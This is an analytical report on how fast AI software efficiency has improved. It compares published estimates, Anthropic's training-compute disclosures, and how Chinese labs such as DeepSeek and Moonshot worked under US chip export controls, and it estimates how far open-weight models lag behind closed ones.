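The highest estimates come from a December 2025 analysis, the same one that distinguished catch-up progress from frontier progress. It measures how the compute needed to match an earlier score fell across models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the first model to reach that level and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.

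The median rate across the levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average on a logarithmic scale is 57, reported as 60. The individual rates range from a factor of 2 a year for an index score of 50 to almost 30,000 for a score of 45. The median is the safer estimate because the weighted average depends heavily on the highest rate, which comes from a trend of less than seven months in 2025. Without that rate, the weighted average would fall to about 25.

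One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. If a developer uses ten times more compute than it needs, the next competent developer to reach the same score will appear to have made a tenfold software improvement. When the author re-ran the analysis without those models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the objection had been wrong as stated.

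The critic still thought it a bad sign that removing essentially one model changed the average that much. The author was not very confident in the exact numbers either, and expected catch-up progress over the following year to be about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold. The critic's forecast for one particular model implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year. Their forecasts were therefore similar, although the critic expected this sort of measurement to overstate software progress.

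There are good reasons to expect that. Later models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the benchmarks, or on the questions themselves. Many also reason at length before answering, so they use less training compute but more compute for each answer. Missing data may matter too, because the author had no reliable compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute. Including o1 would have raised the starting point's efficiency and made the later fall less steep.

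### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | Factor a year | Models from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), all models together | 2.7–3.5 | 2023 onwards | Pretraining and post-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), model families | 6 | 2023 onwards | Pretraining and post-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), compute and date together | 20 | 2023 onwards | Pretraining and post-training |
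| December 2025 analysis | 16–57 | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training |

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. The 2024 estimate leaves it out, while the later ones include it because it affects benchmark scores. Catch-up estimates are higher still, partly because distillation lets a small model copy a larger one. Even the middle three rows, which use the same capability scale, differ by a factor of about 7 because they measure the value of compute differently. Much of the spread between 3 and 60 therefore comes from differences in method, and the table does not show that progress accelerated from one to the other.

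In February 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that much of the measured trend is an artefact. He relied on ablation results from Gundlach and colleagues, in which most of the gain came from the Transformer and a corrected balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger compute budgets. In a regression that assumes steady progress, their growing value would look like a steady supply of new inventions.

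This is a strong objection to the factor of 22,000, but a weaker one to the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, whose main analysis uses only models from 2023 onwards. Nearly all of these were Transformers, and the corrected balance was already public, so neither change can explain much of a sixfold annual gain. Byrnes could reply that the gain came from better data and post-training instead, and that the learning algorithm itself has improved slowly. That may well be right, but developers under a compute cap would benefit from better data and post-training too.

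The size of the artefact also depends on how much the compared models differ in training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts networks, which give a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A study that spans both budgets would count the whole rise as progress, but a company that compares its new recipe with one from a few months earlier, at almost the same budget, would hardly notice it. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their own progress by comparing recipes at similar budgets. If so, their internal figures would be a better guide than a nine-year regression, but they haven't published them in enough detail to be used this way.

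### Falling prices for running models

Prices for using AI models have fallen faster than training efficiency has risen, according to most of these estimates. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of about 50. A price depends on the size of the model, the chips it runs on, the efficiency of the serving software and the seller's profit margin, but not directly on how much compute went into training. These figures are therefore not rates of algorithmic progress, though people sometimes quote them that way.

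Distillation probably explains a large part of the fall. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model one-twentieth the size on the large model's outputs. If the small model does equally well on some benchmark, the price of achieving that score may fall twentyfold. But training the small model slightly increased the developer's total training compute. A catch-up analysis that counts only the second training run would show a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

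This problem affects frontier estimates less. Ho and colleagues removed the distilled models they knew of, and putting them back lowered the annual factor only from 6 to about 5. They add that some frontier models, such as o3, may also be partly distilled.

Cheaper models would still be valuable under a compute cap, since chips no longer needed to serve users could run experiments or train new models. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so if frontier progress slowed, distillation would later lower prices more slowly too.

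### What Anthropic disclosed about training compute

All of these estimates need figures for training compute, which the leading companies usually keep secret. In December 2026 Anthropic released some information about the training compute of its Claude models. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure, also reports Kaplan's view that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one training run.

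This is important evidence about frontier progress, which the catch-up studies can't measure. The data behind the *Rosetta Stone* estimate include 2025 models trained with an estimated 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If that figure is about right, Anthropic advanced the frontier a year later with less than a quarter of the compute. Better software must then have more than made up for the smaller training run.

The limit applies only to single training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also described compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need a lot of it. A training run can also benefit from compute not counted in its total, for example if a larger model wrote some of the training text. Anthropic may not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors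 do, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the Claude models. The effect on estimates of software progress depends on whether the error changed over time. If outsiders had always guessed twice the true figure, the ratio between an old model's compute and a new one's would be correct, and so would the rate of progress. If they were right about the models of 2023 but guessed four times too high for those of 2026, they would have missed a fourfold reduction in compute over three years, and a measured rate of 6× a year should be 6 × 4^(1/3), or about 9.5× a year.

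So if public figures have become more exaggerated, software has improved faster than the estimates suggest. The published estimates may not change much, though, because their data end in 2025, the December 2025 analysis used only models with fairly reliable compute figures, and the value of k in the *Rosetta Stone* estimate comes from Llama models. The disclosure matters more for extending these trends through 2026.

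*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) includes a discussion in which Vladimir Nesov revises an estimate that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now considers a figure about four times lower. About a factor of two reflects less use of chips, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The other factor of two comes from assuming 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which performs about half as many operations in the same time. Two models trained on the same machines for the same time can therefore differ twofold in FLOP.

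Nesov also notes that "most" models allows for exceptions, and suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, which rules out the simplest way they could have been misleading.

### Gains after pretraining

The same disclosure gives pretraining losses and capability scores for several pairs of models, so readers can see how much improvement came after pretraining. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues, but its scale differs from Epoch's.

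| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within each company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) mentions that the models were tested under different settings, so capability scores are not perfectly comparable across the two companies either. Neither problem affects the main result. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores 10.5 points higher on capability than the first. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A study that used only pretraining loss would find almost no progress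 between GPT-4o and o3.

These gains are large compared with the overall trend. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 eight months later. The gain of 0.41 is slightly more than the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 a year would predict, even though pretraining loss hardly changed. At the average k of 0.168, the gain is equivalent to using about 11 times as much training compute. The k values from individual Llama families give factors from 8 to 30.

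In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues studied how much models can improve after pretraining. The methods they examined included prompting a model to work step by step, letting it use tools and fine-tuning it on examples. Most of the methods improved results on a relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In 2024, developers began to put much more compute into improving models after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning.

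The Sonnet figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the recent gain came from software and how much from added compute. If reinforcement learning raised total training compute by 10%, a capability gain equivalent to 11 times the compute leaves a factor of 10 for software. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, doubling the total, software accounts for a factor of 5.5, or about 70% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. With total training compute held fixed, most of the gain therefore counts as software unless reinforcement learning used several times as much compute as pretraining, which seems unlikely for models of that period.

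This leaves out the compute used to run the models. The score of 2.22 is for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that could produce up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, while the older model answered more or less directly. On the same hardware, the newer model would take much longer to answer, and it would lose some of its advantage if it had to answer as quickly as the older one.

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. OpenAI described o3 as using an order of magnitude more compute than o1, both for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at run time. If o1 introduced a new method and o3 mostly expanded it, this suggests that the method added more points than the later tenfold increase in compute. However, o1 also needed some reinforcement-learning compute, and the points on the scale may not all be equally hard to gain.

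Under a compute cap, developers could have made the first step, and part of the second by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. By one rough guess, additional compute was about 30 times as effective in post-training as in pretraining in 2025, which suggests that developers had been putting far too little compute into post-training. But moving compute helps only until additional compute is about equally effective in both. After that, a developer who wants to expand reinforcement learning tenfold needs more chips or a better method.

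Trends in capability scores are consistent with a change of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with entries up to late 2026), nostalgebraist argues that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at the same rate in 2024, and then their rate showed a similar doubling in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, each company accelerated once, when it adopted the method. Others attribute the second speed-up to AI systems helping with the research, and the timing alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

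Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The loss of Anthropic's models stayed at 0.279 for the three Sonnet models, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Nesov guesses that methods first used in 2026 are equivalent to about three times as much pretraining compute. But capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much, so estimates of algorithmic progress for 2026 will show a much larger acceleration if they are based on pretraining loss than if they are based on benchmarks.

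## AI labs under chip restrictions

Most of the models used in the statistical estimates came from developers who could buy as many chips as they could afford. Chinese AI labs have not been able to do that since October 2022, when the United States began restricting which chips they could buy. These labs are the closest real case to a compute cap, because the restrictions affect research and running models as well as training. But their compute kept growing, so they show how labs progress when they have less compute than their rivals and it grows more slowly, which is a milder condition than a fixed total.

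### What Chinese labs could buy

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips, but the government banned those too in late 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia could still sell the H20, which has plenty of fast memory for running models but only about 15% of the H100's computing speed. The government required licences for it in spring 2025 and began granting them that summer, though Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 the US began allowing exports of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100, but in July a US official still called exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful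 H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 they had permission to buy, and Beijing wanted them to keep such chips outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

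Estimates of China's share of AI compute under the chip restrictions depend on which chips they count. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the US. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI notes that their share had been falling. The 5% excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would raise the 5% to about 7.5%, and they would make up about a third of China's total.

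China's stock of AI compute can grow even as its share of the world total falls. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so if China's share had halved that year, its own stock would still have grown by half. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese chips have not made up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, largely because it can't get enough fast memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

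Export rules only partly explain the compute gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably own less compute even if they could buy any chip.

### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

DeepSeek, a lab funded by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best case to study because it publishes its methods in detail. It started with an advantage over most Chinese labs because High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December 2024, and trained both on H800s.

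Both are mixture-of-experts models. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small subnetworks, called experts. Each token passes through 8 selected experts and one more that is always active, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A network that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute. It would also have been a better model, so the compute-equivalent gain is smaller than 18.

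The second saving is in memory. When a Transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token and uses them to produce the next one. An ordinary design with V3's dimensions would store 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's version of attention stores 57 times fewer. It keeps a compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and computes the keys and values from them when needed. *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) reports that memory for keys and values fell by 93% compared with the lab's previous model, though some of that came from using fewer bits for each number. The saving mainly helps when running a model, because one chip can then serve more users at once.

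V3 also did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover a small range of values, so one unusually large number can cause the rest to be rounded to almost zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that a large number affects only its own block, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

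The fourth saving is the one most directly connected with the export controls. A token's eight experts may be on different chips, so the chips constantly have to send data to one another. On V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips in the same machine could exchange about 160 gigabytes per second, and chips in different machines about 50. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), sending the data would have taken about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek dealt with this in three ways:

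- It limited each token to experts on at most four machines.
- It sent a token to each machine only once over the slow network and passed it on inside the machine over the faster links.
- It arranged the work so that a chip calculates on one batch while the data for another are travelling.

If the two tasks take equally long and overlap completely, the last change alone halves the training time. But the communication code permanently occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%. Much of this engineering went into recovering speed that Nvidia had removed to comply with the export rules.

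DeepSeek's figures allow a rough comparison on fixed hardware. V2 needed 172,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) per trillion training tokens. V3, seven months later and on the same type of chip, needed 180,000. V3 has 1.76 times as many active parameters, so it did 1.76 times as much calculation per token in 1.04 times the chip time. Each chip was therefore doing about 1.7 times as much useful work per hour. The 8-bit arithmetic and better communication code probably account for most of that gain.

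### What 2.8 million GPU-hours leave out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $5.576 million. Meta had used 30.8 million H100 GPU-hours, about 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1-405B, which V3 beat on most benchmarks. However, Meta's model used all of its parameters on every token and was not efficient even for its time.

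DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million covers only V3's official training run, and excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. Many people mistook it for the full cost of building V3. V3's post-training used reasoning examples from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the 5,000 hours can't include developing R1.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large the missing part is, but the number of chips DeepSeek had gives some idea. The 2,048 H800s alone can supply 17.9 million GPU-hours a year, more than six times what V3's final run used. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker H800s and H20s. If so, V3's final run took less than 1% of DeepSeek's available chip time for a year.

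### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek later put the cost of this step at $294,000. Like the V3 figure, this covers only part of the total cost, since R1 started from a model that had already cost millions.

DeepSeek acknowledged the limits of such savings when it released V3.2 in December 2025. The lab reported that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and said it planned to increase that compute.

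V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, three times as much as V3. V4 came out 16 months after V3, so DeepSeek's largest pretraining run grew by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

V4-Flash, the smaller version, is better evidence of software progress. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, before post-training, it beats V3.2 on most benchmarks, and V3.2 builds on V3's pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore at least 1.3, and probably well above that, since this figure counts only the reduction in compute and not the improvement in performance.

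V4's largest savings are in running the model on very long texts. It combines the stored entries for several tokens into one, and in some layers uses only the entries most likely to matter. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculations per new token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for stored entries. DeepSeek also adopted Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, and stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit numbers save memory, but current chips don't process them any faster in V4's calculations. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could process them a third more efficiently.

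### Moonshot and Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, also trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used.

Moonshot kept most of V3's design but increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 and still used eight at a time. In its experiments, a model that used one in eight of its experts needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss as a model that used one in 48. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. Keeping V3's number would have raised the compute needed to run the model on long texts by 83% and lowered its loss by about 1%.

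K2's other main change was a modified version of the Muon optimizer. Ordinary Muon tended to make training unstable at this scale because some values in the attention calculation grew too large. Moonshot's version shrinks the parameters that produce these values whenever they pass a limit, and K2 completed its pretraining without any sudden jumps in loss. An unstable run can waste weeks of chip time, so stability matters more to a lab that doesn't have enough chips to start again.

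A news report put the training cost of a later Kimi model at $4.6 million. In a public question session on Reddit, Moonshot's founders said the number wasn't official and that the cost was hard to state because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

### Training on Huawei chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model that Huawei trained on its own Ascend chips. The model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, which makes it similar in size to DeepSeek's V3, and it performs about as well as R1. Huawei's engineers first ran the training at 18.9% of the chips' theoretical speed, on about 4,000 chips. They raised this to 30% on about 6,000 chips, mostly by better scheduling calculation and communication. The same type of chip then did 1.6 times as much useful work, close to the factor of 1.7 between DeepSeek's V2 and V3.

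Chinese chips can train a large model, but some labs have had difficulty with them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend to run the model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they could still use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

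This seems to be changing. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Meituan used about eight times as many chips as Huawei used for Pangu.

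### How far behind are the Chinese models?

In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October.

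The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often use such figures to estimate the gap between the two countries, though they are imperfect for this. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, even though Amazon has no trouble buying chips.

The choice of test matters a great deal even for a single model. These are estimates of the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro when it came out in April 2026:

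| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| General index from Artificial Analysis, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, for reasoning | 3–6 |
| Cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 4–7 |
| One benchmark discussed under *How far behind are open models?* | 5–9 |

The AISI range also covers another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The lag in the last row depends on which earlier closed model counts as the match.

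Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks more easily than to private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, and finds that open models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. General indexes use well-known tests, while AISI runs its own. Cybersecurity tests also reward long sequences of correct actions, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro does slightly worse than the leading closed models on such tasks.

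A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI finds an average gap of 8 points on its capability index since January 2026, which it converts to a lag of four months. At that rate of 2 points a month, an error of 3 points in a model's score would change its lag by about six weeks. If the leaders slowed down, the same 8-point gap would equal a longer lag. The lag can also jump when a leader releases a new model, so a model that looks nearly level one week can be months behind the next.

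These comparisons can include only released models, and only tasks that have benchmarks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If benchmarks for those tasks appear late, general indexes will understate the gap.

### How long a lag should one expect?

Suppose a leading lab reaches some level of capability, and a second lab has the same methods but a fraction 1/G of the compute. If it relies only on efficiency gains of a factor r a year, it reaches the same level when those gains add up to G:

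lag in months = 12 × ln G / ln r

The two central estimates from the regressions put efficiency gains at threefold and sixfold a year. At those rates, a lab with a tenth of the compute would lag by 25 and 15 months respectively. The observed lag is shorter, at three to ten months.

Part of the difference comes from the assumption that the second lab's compute stays fixed. If its compute grows by a factor of g a year, ln r becomes ln (r × g), because both kinds of growth help the lab catch up. The table uses g = 2.25, the yearly growth factor between V3 and V4-Pro.

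| Leader's advantage in compute | Follower's compute | Lag at 3× a year | Lag at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Fixed | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | Grows 2.25× a year | 14 | 11 |
| 5 times | Fixed | 18 | 11 |
| 5 times | Grows 2.25× a year | 10 | 7 |
| 2 times | Fixed | 8 | 5 |

At the catch-up rates of 16 to 57 times a year from the December 2025 analysis, even a lab with a tenth of the compute and no compute growth would lag by only 7 to 10 months. But using those rates here would be partly circular, because they are based partly on Chinese models catching up with American ones.

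### What makes the lag shorter

A smaller gap in training compute is probably the largest factor. V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic used less than 10^26 for most of its 2026 models and far less for many of them, so the gap may often have been less than tenfold. If it was fivefold, which is a guess, and DeepSeek's compute kept growing, the expected lag is 7 to 10 months, about the same as on the private benchmarks. Including post-training would raise V4-Pro's total and narrow the gap further. The gap in total compute owned by each lab is likely much wider than the gap in one training run.

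Smuggled and rented chips are one reason the gap isn't larger. If a third of China's compute is smuggled and labs rely on smuggled chips to the same degree, losing them would lengthen the lag by about 3 to 4 months on the same formula. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Two months earlier, Nvidia had responded to similar reports by saying it had seen no evidence of such smuggling. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad came too late to affect any of the models discussed here. Its threshold equals about 760 H100s, little more than a third of V3's cluster by the measure the rule uses, so the rule could make it much harder to rent enough chips for a large training run.

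V4's report credits Muon, an architectural idea called hyper-connections and a distillation method to earlier published work, and K2 follows V3's design. The calculation above already assumes that both labs have equally good methods, so publication can't bring the lag below the figures in the table unless the follower's methods are better than the leader's. It can explain why the follower isn't even further behind.

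Distillation lets a follower benefit from compute that the leader paid for. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of training the same open model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47% on a difficult mathematics contest, while training on R1's outputs brought it to 72.6%. The second method used about 800,000 examples across all subjects, a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

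American labs say Chinese developers have trained on their models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has similarly accused DeepSeek since January 2025. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek responded that it had not deliberately included outputs from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining, but that web pages it had collected contained many of them. It also denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

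If Anthropic's figures are right, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to explain much of V4's general ability, though they could have helped with particular skills. The 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot are over four times the number of examples in the R1 experiment, so they could have mattered considerably. We can't tell from either number how the lab used the data, and distillation can't explain efficiency gains like those from V3's communication code or V4's attention design.

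If public and private benchmarks measure similar abilities, benchmark tuning accounts for the four-month difference between the lags measured on them. Tuning makes the measured lag shorter than the real one. American labs also tune their models to benchmarks, so the difference reflects only how much more Chinese and other open developers do it.

### Do the labs consider compute their main limit?

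Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the lab's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Moonshot's founders wrote in a Reddit session that they had fewer and worse chips than American labs, but that they "put every card into good use".

In the interview, nearly two years into the export controls, Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their architectures and training methods were weaker. He thought that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again, to about four times as much compute, and that Chinese labs also had less compute available.

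### Did scarcity cause the savings?

After DeepSeek released V3 and R1, many commentators concluded that the export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become more efficient. This view has some merit. DeepSeek probably would not have written its communication code that way if its chips had full-speed links, and a lab with more chips has less reason to spend months on such work.

DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit on how many machines a token's experts could be spread across, after DeepSeek redesigned how it divides work among chips. The limit had evidently been a compromise forced by the hardware, and a lab with better links between machines would have gained little from inventing it.

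DeepSeek's other savings have little to do with the restrictions. Google researchers were training mixture-of-experts language models in 2017 and published a way to shrink the memory used by attention in 2019. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed formats for 8-bit arithmetic in 2022, and Nvidia's H100 supports it directly. DeepSeek improved on all of these techniques, but unrestricted companies had already pursued each one, because any developer benefits from making models cheaper to train and run.

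American labs reached similar efficiency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, uses only 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, fewer than V3. gpt-oss-120b may have benefited from OpenAI's larger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls, which is a reason for some caution, but Anthropic's later figures on training compute are consistent with his claims.

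American labs publish few of their methods, so outsiders know about DeepSeek's efficiency gains but few of the American labs' own. DeepSeek is also the best known of dozens of Chinese labs, most of which faced the same chip restrictions and produced nothing comparable. Both facts make chip scarcity seem to have spurred more progress than it probably did.

A shortage of chips also directly limits research into using them more efficiently, because the experiments need chips. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba's researchers were "stretched thin" because serving customers took up most of their chips.

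## When the compute used for research is also limited

The comparisons so far did not limit research compute, and developers of chess engines, solvers and language models had more and more of it. Even the Chinese labs, which had to ration both experiments and training runs, had more compute each year. If developers found better methods by running experiments, part of the software progress came indirectly from better hardware, and a compute cap would remove that part. How much it would remove depends on whether more researchers, or AI systems doing researchers' work, can make up for the experiments that a capped lab can't run.

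### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Stockfish's developers usually can't tell by reading a code change whether it makes the engine stronger. They send it to Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, which plays the changed engine against the current one. Fishtest has used thousands of CPU-years on these games (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year).

Detecting a small improvement can take tens of thousands of games. Suppose a change adds 2 Elo points, which gives the new version an expected score of 50.29% against the old one. If 73% of games are draws, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, and the average of *n* games has a standard deviation of 0.26/√*n*. The new version's advantage of 0.0029 points per game equals two standard deviations of that average after about 33,000 games. At half a minute a game, that takes one processor 11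 days. A change that adds 1 Elo point would take four times as many games. Fishtest saves some games by stopping a test once the result is clear, but it also has to test the many changes that turn out not to help.

A programmer with a single computer could run only about thirty such tests a year. So Stockfish's gains on fixed run-time hardware came partly from research compute that was not fixed. The tests also take more compute as the engine improves, because the remaining improvements tend to be smaller.

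### Returns to research effort

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure how strongly progress depends on research effort. They used a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If research input grows by 10% a year for long enough, efficiency ends up growing by about r times 10% a year.

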